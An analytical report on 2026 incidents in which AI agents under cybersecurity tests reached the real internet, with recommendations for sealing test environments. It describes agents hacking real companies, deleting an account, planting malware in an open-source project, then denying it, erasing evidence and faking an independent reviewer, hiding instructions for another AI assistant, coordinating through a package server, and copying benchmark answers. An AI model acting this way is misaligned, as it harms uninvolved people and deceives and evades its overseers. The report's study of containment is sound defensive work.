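For packages, the objection is largely about convenience. A prepared collection can hold the same code as the public one, and the agent can install it with the same commands. An agent may occasionally need a package that is missing from the collection, but the operator can review the request, add the package and rerun the test.

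Open web access can make a test less accurate. *Arctic-SWE* describes an audit of 731 attempts by agents to repair real faults in public software. The correct repairs were often already online. In 57% of the cases of cheating, the agent found the published repair on the web and copied it, and in another 9% it found the repair in the project's version history. One leading model had looked up the repair in 63% of its apparent successes on the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. When the auditors closed both routes, its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and their own model's score fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Some of the fall may come from losing legitimate help, such as online manuals. But a score that includes copied answers overstates how well the model can solve problems nobody has solved yet, which is usually what the developer wants to know.

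The harm lasts longer in training than in testing. A tester can discard an inflated score and repeat the test in a sealed environment, but a model rewarded for looking up answers learns to do so, and the developer has to retrain it. Telling the agent not to search is a weak substitute for blocking its route to the internet. Angulo and colleagues refuse to count such instructions as a control, because the result would then depend on whether the agent obeys them.

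Some tests need web pages, for instance when the agent has to compare prices or summarise the news. A saved copy of the relevant pages is often enough, and it makes the test repeatable because every model sees the same pages. But it can't show how an agent copes with a live site that changes or requires a login, and OpenAI still allows live fetching for some lower-risk research, case by case. A live-fetching service should at least refuse uploads and logins, which would have stopped agents from using exposed tokens through the web cache in May. An agent could still leak some information by putting a message in the address of a page it requests.

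The case for open internet access is weakest for the most dangerous tests. For an ExploitGym task, the agent needs a copy of the vulnerable program and the tools to build and run it. The tester can put all of these in the sandbox before the agent starts.

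## When a test environment is wrongly believed to be offline

OpenAI's agents had to exploit a flaw in a package server to reach the internet. In several other tests in 2026, agents reached it without exploiting a flaw, because the people running the tests wrongly thought the environment was offline. Most of the known cases happened in environments belonging to Irregular, a company that tests unreleased models for the leading AI developers.

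After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the review found six runs, across three incidents, in which Claude broke into the real systems of outside organisations. All six involved Irregular's environment. In September Anthropic added a seventh run, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. By then it had searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

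### A prompt that contradicted the network

Irregular built the fictional companies, their machines and the network that connected them. Anthropic supplied the models and told them in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. The network did have internet access. Anthropic reports that neither it nor Irregular knew this, and blames a misunderstanding between the two.

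Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* helps explain how this misunderstanding can arise. Irregular argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. A developer therefore has to ask about each of an evaluator's environments rather than assume they are all offline. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, often with different settings. On that schedule, Irregular and the developer could easily each assume the other had checked the prompt against the environment's actual network access.

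The sentence in the prompt only described a network block that somebody else was supposed to have set. It didn't tell the models to stay offline, and even that instruction would have been a weak substitute for a block. Because the description was false, it made matters worse by giving the models a reason to treat every system they could reach as part of the exercise.

### The four incidents

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, and none of the prompts specified which systems the model could attack. The models ran without the classifiers that protect Anthropic's public products but had their usual safety training.

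In one exercise, Irregular gave the fictional target a name that matched a real company's domain. Claude Opus 4.7 confused the two in four runs. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions attacking the correct target without finding the flag. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the target and found the real company's website. It downloaded the users' email addresses, read their chat histories and deleted an account.

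Claude Mythos 5 was attacking a different fictional company when it found a document telling the company's staff to install a certain Python package. No such package existed on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, so the model decided to publish a malicious one under that name and wait for the company to install it. It spent most of the run trying to open a PyPI account, which required an email address. Most email providers required a phone number, so the model tried to find money to pay for one, and eventually found a free provider that didn't need one.

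PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database, much as OpenAI's agents did with credentials from Hugging Face's dataset-processing machines.

The third incident involved an unreleased research model. Its target machine shut down partway through the test because somebody had set it to run for only 24 hours. The model searched for the target elsewhere, scanned roughly 9,000 other machines and broke into one company's application using basic methods. It stopped when it identified the company as real.

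In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model tried to end the test, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the command from working. It tried seven more times. Between attempts, it went onto the internet, gained administrator access to a stranger's machine and read one person's personal information.

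| Model | Runs | Route to the internet | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Direct connection | Accepted that it was real and continued |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Credentials it found during the exercise | Noticed, then decided it was simulated |
| Research model | 1 | Through the target machines | Decided it was simulated, later stopped |
| Early Opus 4.6 | 1 | Same as the research model | Treated it as part of the exercise |

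### How the false belief worked

A capture-the-flag prompt is an instruction to attack. If the model also believes that it can't reach the outside world, it can conclude that whatever it reaches is a permitted target. Mythos 5 reasoned this way almost explicitly. It noted that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but decided it was on a simulated internet and continued. When security scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors. The research model reasoned about the question for about 50,000 tokens and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet.

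Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It correctly identified the company as real, but assumed that the organisers had arranged for it to take part. Anthropic tested this by replaying the run with altered evidence. With the evidence unchanged, the model went on to access the site in about 69% of replays. Adding a registration record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the site forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining access was harmless reading. A firm note from the operator cut the rate to zero. Telling this model that it had no permission would therefore have been more effective than telling it that the target was real.

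The false belief explains less of Mythos 5's behavior than it first appears to, because the model seems to have used the sentence about having no internet access partly as an excuse. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the run in isolation, and they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in about 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed the moment before it committed to publishing the package, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time in either case. An unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing by that route, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the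 same thing.

In July, Anthropic had pointed out that the only model to stop was also the newest of the three it then knew about. This was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but the company warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. The warning was justified, because when Anthropic later replayed the research model's run from the point where it had stopped, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. A small chance of stopping at each step might still add up over a long run, but it is not a reliable safeguard.

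### Operational failure or misalignment

Anthropic initially judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the main fault was in how people had set up the tests, not in how the models behaved. There is a lot to support this. The models kept working on their assigned tasks and never tried to hide what they were doing. The company also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

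Opus 4.7 identified the system it was attacking as real in all four of its runs, but it did not stop for that reason in any of them. A human tester who found a stranger's customer database during an exercise ought to stop and ask. The open connection let the model reach the company's website, but it does not explain why the model deleted somebody's account there.

By September Anthropic had largely abandoned its July conclusion. It now identifies two forms of misalignment in the incidents. One is biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and the other is recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic concedes that in July it relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It also thinks it was a mistake to omit from Mythos 5's training some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. In a simulated version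 of the tests, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was fake, which was true.

The revised view is more convincing because it is based on experiments as well as the models' own explanations. The operational failure is still just as important, because closing the connection would have prevented all seven intrusions, whereas even the newest models still behave badly in about a third of simulated runs. The model's conduct determines how much damage follows once isolation has failed.

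So far this is Anthropic's assessment of its own models. In September the company signed an agreement with METR, the nonprofit that also investigated the OpenAI incident, for an independent review lasting at least eight weeks. METR gets access to a wide range of transcripts, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it. METR (2026) has also done an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

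### One evaluator and four developers

Irregular's other customers had similar incidents. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, and two days later Irregular notified OpenAI of an incident involving OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI (2026), a model that had been told it had no internet access attacked a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name. It also found and used credentials for the site.

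Meta's case became public in early August. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Meta said its model had broken into a real company whose website used the fictional target's name. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites a source who said the model had changed the company's internal systems. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective.

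Google confirmed its own incidents only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, quotes the newspaper's report that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May during a test run by Irregular. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Google said the model ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real. Google had known about the incidents since July but thought they didn't warrant disclosure because they had caused no harm.

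Developers have good reasons to share an evaluator. Few companies can build realistic attack scenarios, and a specialist can improve them using what it learns from each customer. But the customers are also all exposed to the evaluator's mistakes, and each depends on the others, or on the evaluator, to report a fault.

Irregular has not been very forthcoming. In early August it declined to say whether the fault had affected other customers, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Its own account, published in mid-August, attributes everything to "a single evaluation scenario". That conflicts with Anthropic's report, in which each of the three July incidents had a different scenario. Irregular also wrote that it had waited for all the relevant customers to comment publicly, but Google's confirmation came a month later. That statement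 was wrong unless Irregular regarded Google's case as separate.

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a similar criticism in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*: "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He also noticed that Irregular gives three explanations for the clash of names: human oversight, the real domain not being widely known, and people constantly registering new domains. Irregular's plan to keep rechecking names would directly address only the last.

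### Kimi K3 and the question of who configures the sandbox

Responsibility can also be unclear between the people who write testing software and the people who use it. In August the US startup Frontier Security reported on its tests of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Frontier had expected its sandbox to prevent outside access, but it allowed connections to GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Ticong (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* that the model discovered it could reach GitHub, copied the benchmark's official files and searched them for the answers, but didn't attack anyone.

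Frontier had built the environment with Inspect, AISI's free evaluation software, and described the open connection as a leak in the sandbox. AISI called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users are responsible for configuring Inspect. AISI has the better argument about responsibility, because only the people running a test know which connections it needs. They therefore have to check the configuration even if they didn't write the software.

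Frontier's chief executive also suggested that Kimi K3 lacks internal guardrails that other models have. To show this, Frontier would need to give other models the same opportunity to cheat, and the audit in *Arctic-SWE* found that other agents also copy published answers. Security Affairs' *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* raises the more worrying possibility that other models have already cheated this way without anyone noticing. If so, published scores on the benchmark partly reflect the testers' network settings.

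### Checks before each run

Trying to connect to the internet from inside the test environment would reveal an open connection in seconds. Rehearsing the test and watching for trouble is a poor way to find one. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At that rate, 100 rehearsal runs would have at most about a 1% chance of producing an incident.

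Testers need to try every route out of the environment. A check from the agent's own machine would have caught the direct connection that Opus 4.7 used, but could have missed the other two routes. The research model got out through its target machines, and Mythos 5 used credentials it found during the exercise. Testers should attempt a connection from each machine in the environment and with each credential they placed there. A simple method is to set up their own computer on the internet and confirm that nothing from the environment reaches it. They should repeat the check before every run, since a rebuilt machine or a changed setting can reopen a route.

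Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company now asks of outside evaluators. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model, and the evaluator must verify this before each evaluation. The evaluator should also have the model under test look for ways out of the environment beforehand, with instructions to stop and report if it finds one. This search should run under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

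Evaluators should also confirm that the task is possible for the whole run, because agents tend to look elsewhere when it isn't. Anthropic's runs involved up to 34 hours of active work, but the research model's target was set to last for only 24. It also helps to give agents a working command for abandoning a broken task without penalty. When Anthropic replayed that run with such a command, the model used it every time within four turns of finding its target gone. The early Opus 4.6 had one too and tried to use it, so testers should check that the command works.

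Fictional companies in a test need names that can't lead to real ones. Internet standards permanently reserve addresses ending in ".test" or ".example", so nobody can register one for a public website. However, such an address makes the exercise look artificial, and an agent that searches for the company by name may still find a real business. An evaluator that needs a realistic address can register it and keep control of it. Neither precaution would have protected the companies that Mythos 5 and the research model attacked, because those attacks didn't depend on a similar name.

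The prompt should list the permitted targets and actions and state limits as instructions. If somebody has left a connection open, "you do not have internet access" is false, but "you should not access the internet" still applies. Models follow even clear instructions less reliably as a run gets longer. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope into replays of the Mythos 5 run, which originally lasted almost 1,900 actions. The model stopped immediately in 90% of cases when the reminder came immediately before its next turn, but in only 40% when three of its turns came in between.

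Finally, the developer and the evaluator should put in writing who configures the network, who tests it and who may change it. Irregular plans to document each exercise's setup and assumptions with its customers, though Woodward noted that Irregular's account does not name anyone responsible for the improvements. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) went further in a letter to Meta, calling misconfigurations by testing partners "unacceptable" and urging federal standards for testing and containment.

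A written agreement can still be wrong about the network, so the developer should ask for the results of the connection test or, preferably, repeat the test. Anthropic could have done either before it told its models that they were offline.

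## What is lost when guardrails are switched off for a test

In July 2026 AISI ran a test that it had deliberately connected to the internet. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking. Evaluators commonly made both choices at the time, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Between 25 and 28 July, agents in the test took 19 actions on the internet that went beyond the task.

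### The AISI incident

The test used two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where an agent must carry out a long intrusion. AISI was comparing a new range with an existing one, and ran seven models a total of 122 times. OpenAI reports that the prompt told the agents to act as security experts, break into three connected environments and retrieve a final flag. The prompt listed the networks they were allowed to attack and named several systems they weren't, but it gave no rules for using the internet. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools and work much as a human attacker would.

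| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The table isn't a fair ranking of the models. Most of the 17 actions came from a single Mythos 5 agent, and the GPT-5.6 Sol agent used a password-like token that a Mythos 5 agent had left in public. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) adds that AISI's technical report doesn't show that the two models ran under the same conditions.

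The most serious run lasted about 34 hours. When its early attempts on the range failed, the agent searched the public internet for words connected with the exercise. It found an open-source project whose name matched one of them, and then a developer whose email domain appeared in the range's record of recent network lookups. Both matches were coincidences, but the agent concluded that a machine in the range would automatically install new versions of the developer's software. It decided to carry out a supply-chain attack by hiding malicious code in that software and waiting. The developer had nothing to do with AISI, so the plan could only have hurt strangers, including anyone who later downloaded the program.

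On GitHub, the agent proposed a code change that fixed a real bug but also contained hidden malware. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, publicly warned the project's maintainer. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the agent denied the accusation, altered its code to remove the evidence and claimed that the malicious part was left over from private testing. It then used a second account to pose as a user of the software who had reviewed the change and found nothing wrong. According to a summary of its reasoning in a figure from the technical report, which Willison describes, the agent planned to post this endorsement a few minutes after its denial so that the two would look independent. Demir later told Reuters that he hadn't realised he was arguing with an AI, and that the replies had made him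 doubt his conclusion. The maintainer rejected the change.

Meanwhile the agent emailed two developers under invented names and sent them five file transfers. Two contained malicious code, and the agent used the other three to try to persuade the recipient to accept the change. It also hid instructions in a bug report for a developer's AI coding assistant to follow. Demir ran some of the suspicious code in an isolated container to examine it. This briefly gave the agent control of the container, where it looked for GitHub credentials but retrieved none.

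In a separate run, a Mythos 5 agent filled 145 GitHub repositories with a malicious installer and deliberately published an access token for its account. Agents in three other runs found the token and used it. The first agent did not cancel the token and left them a note on how to share the account politely. GPT-5.6 Sol took two out-of-scope actions. It used the token to check whether a machine in the range was contacting GitHub, and it made a server containing attack code reachable from the public internet. The code was meant for the range, and the set-up didn't work. OpenAI notes that the task required neither action.

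AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert. No agent tried to break out of its sandbox, and none needed to, because AISI had already given them internet access.

It is still unclear what the main agent believed. At one point it ruled out an attack on the Python package registry because that would cause real harm. The Hacker News reports that it proposed the malicious change even though it had decided shortly before that the year was probably 2026 and that GitHub was "genuinely real".

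AISI attributes the behaviour partly to the agents' persistence and the difficulty of the task. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, although agents went out of bounds even in some runs with correct instructions. Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes the technical report's admission that clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour. AISI hadn't thought them necessary, partly because the models had been through safety training.

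AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models, and it admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." An earlier test had given it reason to. A mistake had made that test impossible to solve, and a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI also planned to restrict which internet addresses agents could contact, but The Hacker News reports that the work had been waiting since April while staff built harder ranges. Harder ranges give agents more reason to look for another way in, so the delay left AISI without the restriction when it was more necessary.

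### What each missing guardrail would have stopped

A cyber classifier would probably have blocked the malware in the code change. But it would have prevented the incident mainly by stopping the test, because it would also have blocked most of the hacking that AISI wanted to measure. OpenAI says its production classifiers would have flagged work on ExploitGym as unsafe, and GPT-5.5 solved none of that benchmark's tasks with the filters on.

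The public doesn't get models in this configuration, as AISI and OpenAI both stress, but a few organisations get something close to it. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to invited security organisations without the classifiers built into its public counterpart, Fable 5, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. These organisations work with real networks, so the model's behaviour without filters matters outside tests too.

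The production system prompt for OpenAI's coding product, Codex, encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. Testers often use a short, generic prompt instead, which may contain nothing about strangers. A fuller prompt would have given AISI's agent a direct reason not to open false accounts, though the agent could still have opened them.

Approval steps would have given somebody a chance to refuse. A person asked to approve a second GitHub account in the name of an invented reviewer would surely have asked what it was for. But nobody can approve every action in 122 runs when one of them lasts 34 hours, so testers usually let agents work without asking for approval. OpenAI's "auto-review" has another model check any action that needs elevated permissions and either block it or ask the user.

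Safety training is harder to remove, because it is part of the model. Some tests use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to follow instructions without training it to refuse dangerous ones. OpenAI says its research workloads often lack both the safety training and the classifiers of its released models. AISI's agents did have safety training, so the incident shows what can happen when a test removes only some of the guardrails.

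Safety training seems to make a large difference in some models. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises modelled on the incident. All the models ran without cyber classifiers, and another AI model invented the results of their actions, so nothing reached the real internet. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% or fewer, including two that never did. Anthropic got a similar result when it replayed the real run from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

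Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and no classifiers. He is right that combining the two is dangerous, but they can't fully explain the attacks, because even without classifiers, most of the models in the simulated exercises rarely or never went through with one.

It is hard to say how much of the difference comes from better values. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but its reasoning suggests that practical obstacles usually stopped it, and the same was true of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's newer models mostly gave the right reasons, but they also suspected much more often that they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore decline to credit the improvement to training alone. A tester who uses a helpful-only model probably gives up much of whatever restraint does come from safety training.

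### OpenAI's measurement of its production guardrails

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often an agent working on ExploitGym tries to compromise infrastructure outside its task. OpenAI compared the light prompts it normally gives research models with a product's system prompt and harness (the software that runs the model and supplies its tools). In preliminary experiments, the product's prompt and harness cut such attempts by a factor of more than 100.

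This is the best evidence that testers lose something valuable when they remove the production set-up, but it is limited. OpenAI says the rate "can drop" that far, which may describe the best result rather than the typical one. It calls the product ChatGPT in one passage and Codex in another. The prompt and the harness changed together, so outsiders cannot tell which mattered. OpenAI also gives the reduction but not the original rate. If one run in ten had attacked infrastructure before, about one in a thousand would still do so afterwards, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents.

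For a tester, the most important missing figure is the ExploitGym score under each set-up. If the agents solved about as many tasks with the production prompt, OpenAI had little reason to leave the prompt out. If they solved far fewer, the prompt may have suppressed the ability the test was supposed to measure, though part of the drop could also come from agents that no longer cheated.

OpenAI also gave its automatic reviewer the records of some of the runs behind the Hugging Face attack. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. This probably understates its value in one respect, since blocking an early step could have prevented everything that depended on it. But the records can't be used to tell what a persistent agent would have tried after a block, and these agents were good at finding other routes, so in that respect the result overstates the reviewer's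 value.

OpenAI doesn't say how often the reviewer would have flagged permitted actions. This rate matters in a hacking test because the assigned work is also an attack. A reviewer that stopped half of the permitted actions would prevent many incidents but make the test's score worthless.

### Controls that spoil a measurement, and controls that don't

A control interferes with a measurement if it stops the agent from using the ability the tester wants to measure, or makes the agent noticeably worse at it. Most safety controls don't do this in a hacking test.

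| Control | Effect on the score in a hacking test | Sensible setting |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that blocks hacking | Hides the ability | Off |
| Classifier for an unrelated danger, such as biological weapons | Little or none | On |
| Refusals learned in safety training | Can lower the score | Remove only if they do, and only in a sealed environment |
| Production system prompt | May make the agent too cautious | Compare scores with and without it |
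| Approval of risky actions | Can block permitted attacks | On for anything outside the range |
| Scope rules | Little, if they permit all that the task needs | On |
| Network limits | Can deprive the agent of tools | On, with the tools supplied in advance |
| Logging | None, if the agent can't see or change the logs | On |
| Emergency stop | None for runs that stay in scope | On |

The cyber classifier has to be switched off during a capability test because it can hide what the model is able to do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success shows the model has an ability, but the result is only a lower bound, since the model may be able to do more. If the classifier blocks every attempt, the lower bound is zero, which is correct but gives the developer no information about the model's abilities.

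A test can keep its scope rules and still measure what an agent can do. AISI wanted to know how far an agent could get through a simulated network, and a rule against attacking real GitHub users doesn't make that network harder to break into. Professional penetration testers work under such rules, and their clients still learn whether their systems are secure. A scope rule can also make the score more accurate, because if an agent had got the flag with a stranger's help, AISI would have had to work out what the success showed about the agent's ability.

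There is no scientific reason to switch off the emergency stop or logging along with the classifier. An emergency stop affects only runs that have already left the permitted area, except when it goes off by mistake, and the tester can then repeat the run. Logging takes some storage and, with long agent runs, quite a lot of reading, but it doesn't make the agent less capable.

Network limits are the real point of dispute, because evaluators have a serious argument for an open connection.

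### The case for realism

Evaluators worry that a restricted connection, like blocked package installs, can make a model's score too low, which can lead to safeguards that are too weak. If millions of people then use the model, that mistake could do far more damage than losing control of one test.

Real attackers use the internet to look up flaws published that morning, download tools and rent servers. A tester can supply tools in advance, but only those the tester thinks of. A very capable agent might need one that nobody at the institute expected, and its score would then partly reflect how well the tester had anticipated its needs. Realism was also the reason AISI built its own ranges. Ghanem's *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* criticises the earlier practice of adapting public capture-the-flag tasks because those tasks were too simple and included too little defensive monitoring.

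Simulating the internet also has a drawback, because a model that thinks nothing is real may behave differently or not try very hard. In 89% of its runs in AISI's simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated. The rate was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other six models. Simulation therefore still works fairly well for most of them, but it seems to be getting harder with each new OpenAI model.

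AISI says its purpose is to uncover this kind of behaviour. It had never seen an agent try to deceive real people without specific instructions to do so, and a sealed test might not have revealed the behaviour.

These are good arguments for realistic tests, but they don't justify the connection AISI provided. AISI wanted agents to be able to download tools. The actions it later catalogued mostly involved sending something out, such as account registrations, emails, files and code. A connection that let agents fetch public files but not log in or post would have allowed the downloads and stopped most of the rest. (Agents can abuse a download-only connection too, but not nearly as easily.)

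AISI had also accepted unrealistic conditions when it tested Mythos Preview, an earlier model. It said its ranges were easier targets than real companies because they lacked active defenders and defensive tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. It published the result with that caveat, and the result was still useful. AISI could likewise have restricted the connection and reported that the agents had only certain tools, so the score might be somewhat low.

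The simulated exercises uncovered deception without involving real maintainers, with six of the eight models attempting supply-chain attacks. The researchers knew what to simulate because of the real incident. That is a reason to publish incidents in detail, as AISI has done, but it doesn't give evaluators permission to experiment on people who never agreed to take part.

AISI now seems to accept most of this. It already had detailed network controls in all its other evaluations, and it now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident and resumed most evaluation activity around 1 October, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring. AISI evidently thinks the restricted tests are still worth running.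 Irregular, which has a commercial interest in the outcome, wants evaluators to agree urgently on standards for internet access in tests of unreleased models.

Some tests will still need the live internet, for instance to measure how well an agent finds leaked passwords or follows a company's public traces. Even in these tests, the agent needs to read the internet but rarely needs to change anything on it.

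### Instructions that change the result

Whether an instruction to leave strangers alone distorts a test depends on what the test measures. Some tests measure what a model can do, and others measure what it tends to do unprompted. AISI's July test measured ability, so a clear rule would have had little effect on the results. The same rule would have invalidated a test of whether Mythos 5 respects strangers without being told to.

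Järviniemi and colleagues measured how much such a rule matters. They started from the point in the real run just before Mythos 5 proposed its malicious change, and edited the summary that the agent used to remember its earlier work. A simulator supplied the tool results. With 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25.

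An explicit prohibition reduced the rate from 100% to 12%, while a large amount of evidence about who the victim was had no visible effect. This is a strong argument for writing the rule down, but the rule should not be relied on, because an agent that attacks strangers in about one run in eight after being told not to is still dangerous. The 12% figure is uncertain because there were only 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues also point out that scope rules would normally be in the prompt, where a model might give them more weight than it gives a line in its own notes.

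The wording of the rule that defines an agent's scope also matters. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), researchers gave the model simulated hacking exercises with a defined scope, and it sometimes reasoned that attacking outsiders was within that scope. A list of permitted targets leaves room for this argument, because an agent can reason that a stranger's software is a route to the target. The rule should therefore also prohibit certain steps along the way, such as contacting real people or opening accounts on public services. The network should enforce as much of the rule as possible. After its investigation, AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

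A production system prompt is harder to handle than a scope rule because it may also make the agent cautious about permitted work. The tester can measure how much the prompt lowers the score by running a sample of tasks with and without it in a sealed environment. If the difference is small, the tester can leave the prompt on for the full test. Otherwise, the tester can keep the parts about staying within bounds and remove the parts that discourage hacking.

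GPT-5.2 used refusal language in nearly half of its runs on SandboxEscapeBench, so its score was probably too low, and a helpful-only version would give a better estimate. But a developer who removes a model's reluctance to hack a dummy server can't easily be sure that the model will still be reluctant to deceive a stranger. It makes sense to run the ordinary model first, count the refusals, and use the helpful-only version only for the tasks where refusals affected the result. That version shouldn't have any route to the internet, even if a connection would make the test much more realistic.

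AISI plans to have a second model review each action before it happens, but concedes that in cyber tests it is difficult to tell permitted attacks from forbidden ones, because both look like hacking. An action's destination is often a better guide than its content. Breaking into a machine in the range is permitted, while opening a GitHub account isn't, even for a harmless purpose. A reviewer that checked only actions directed outside the range would not interfere with the hacking being measured, and would have had many chances to stop the agent in July.

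The ability to deceive people is the most awkward to test. AISI's technical report calls social engineering a recognised part of hacking, so a rule against it leaves out of the test something that real attackers do. Evaluators can add simulated employees to the range or recruit consenting volunteers. Simulated employees may be easier or harder to fool than real ones, and volunteers are on their guard, so the score will be less certain than one from a purely technical test. But attacks on strangers don't give a reliable score either. The outcome in July depended largely on whether one student happened to look at the code, so it is very little evidence of how persuasive Mythos 5 is.

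## Detecting and stopping a test that leaves its bounds

Logging and an emergency stop don't distort a test's score, but they protect outsiders only if somebody notices that a run has gone wrong and stops it. In most of the 2026 incidents, this took weeks or months.

| Incident | Out of bounds from | First signal to the tester | Run stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face attack | 8 May | 26 May | 19 July |
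| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | August, in a review of old runs | Found only afterwards |
| Anthropic, tests with Irregular | April, and one run in January | Late July, in a review of old runs | Found only afterwards |
| AISI | 25 July | An alert, days later | About an hour after the alert |
| OpenAI, chatbot access | 20 September | About 15 minutes later | About two and a half hours after a person began to look |

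Anthropic had the evidence in its records from the start, but didn't search them until OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. AISI acted quickly once it received an alert, but its agents had already been contacting strangers for days.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself, before OpenAI noticed it, and announced it on 16 July, three days after it ended. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected its data. The two companies connected the attack to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials.

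### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI had its first warning 46 days before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board on the package server and agents reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or understand what it meant. OpenAI explains that this kind of behaviour doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. A researcher who finds agents leaving notes for each other may regard it as curious model behaviour, while a security engineer would probably see an unauthorised connection between machines that were meant to be isolated.

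On 27 June a security tool reported a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find open ones. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and worked out that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists this among several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

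OpenAI doesn't explain the advice. The most likely reason is that port sweeps are normal in a hacking test, so the alert seemed to have an innocent cause. But the package server wasn't a target in the test, so people who knew the traffic came from an evaluation should have asked why an agent was attacking it. The agents had gained administrator rights over the server less than a day earlier, so stopping the run then would have spared OpenAI most of the week in which they controlled it.

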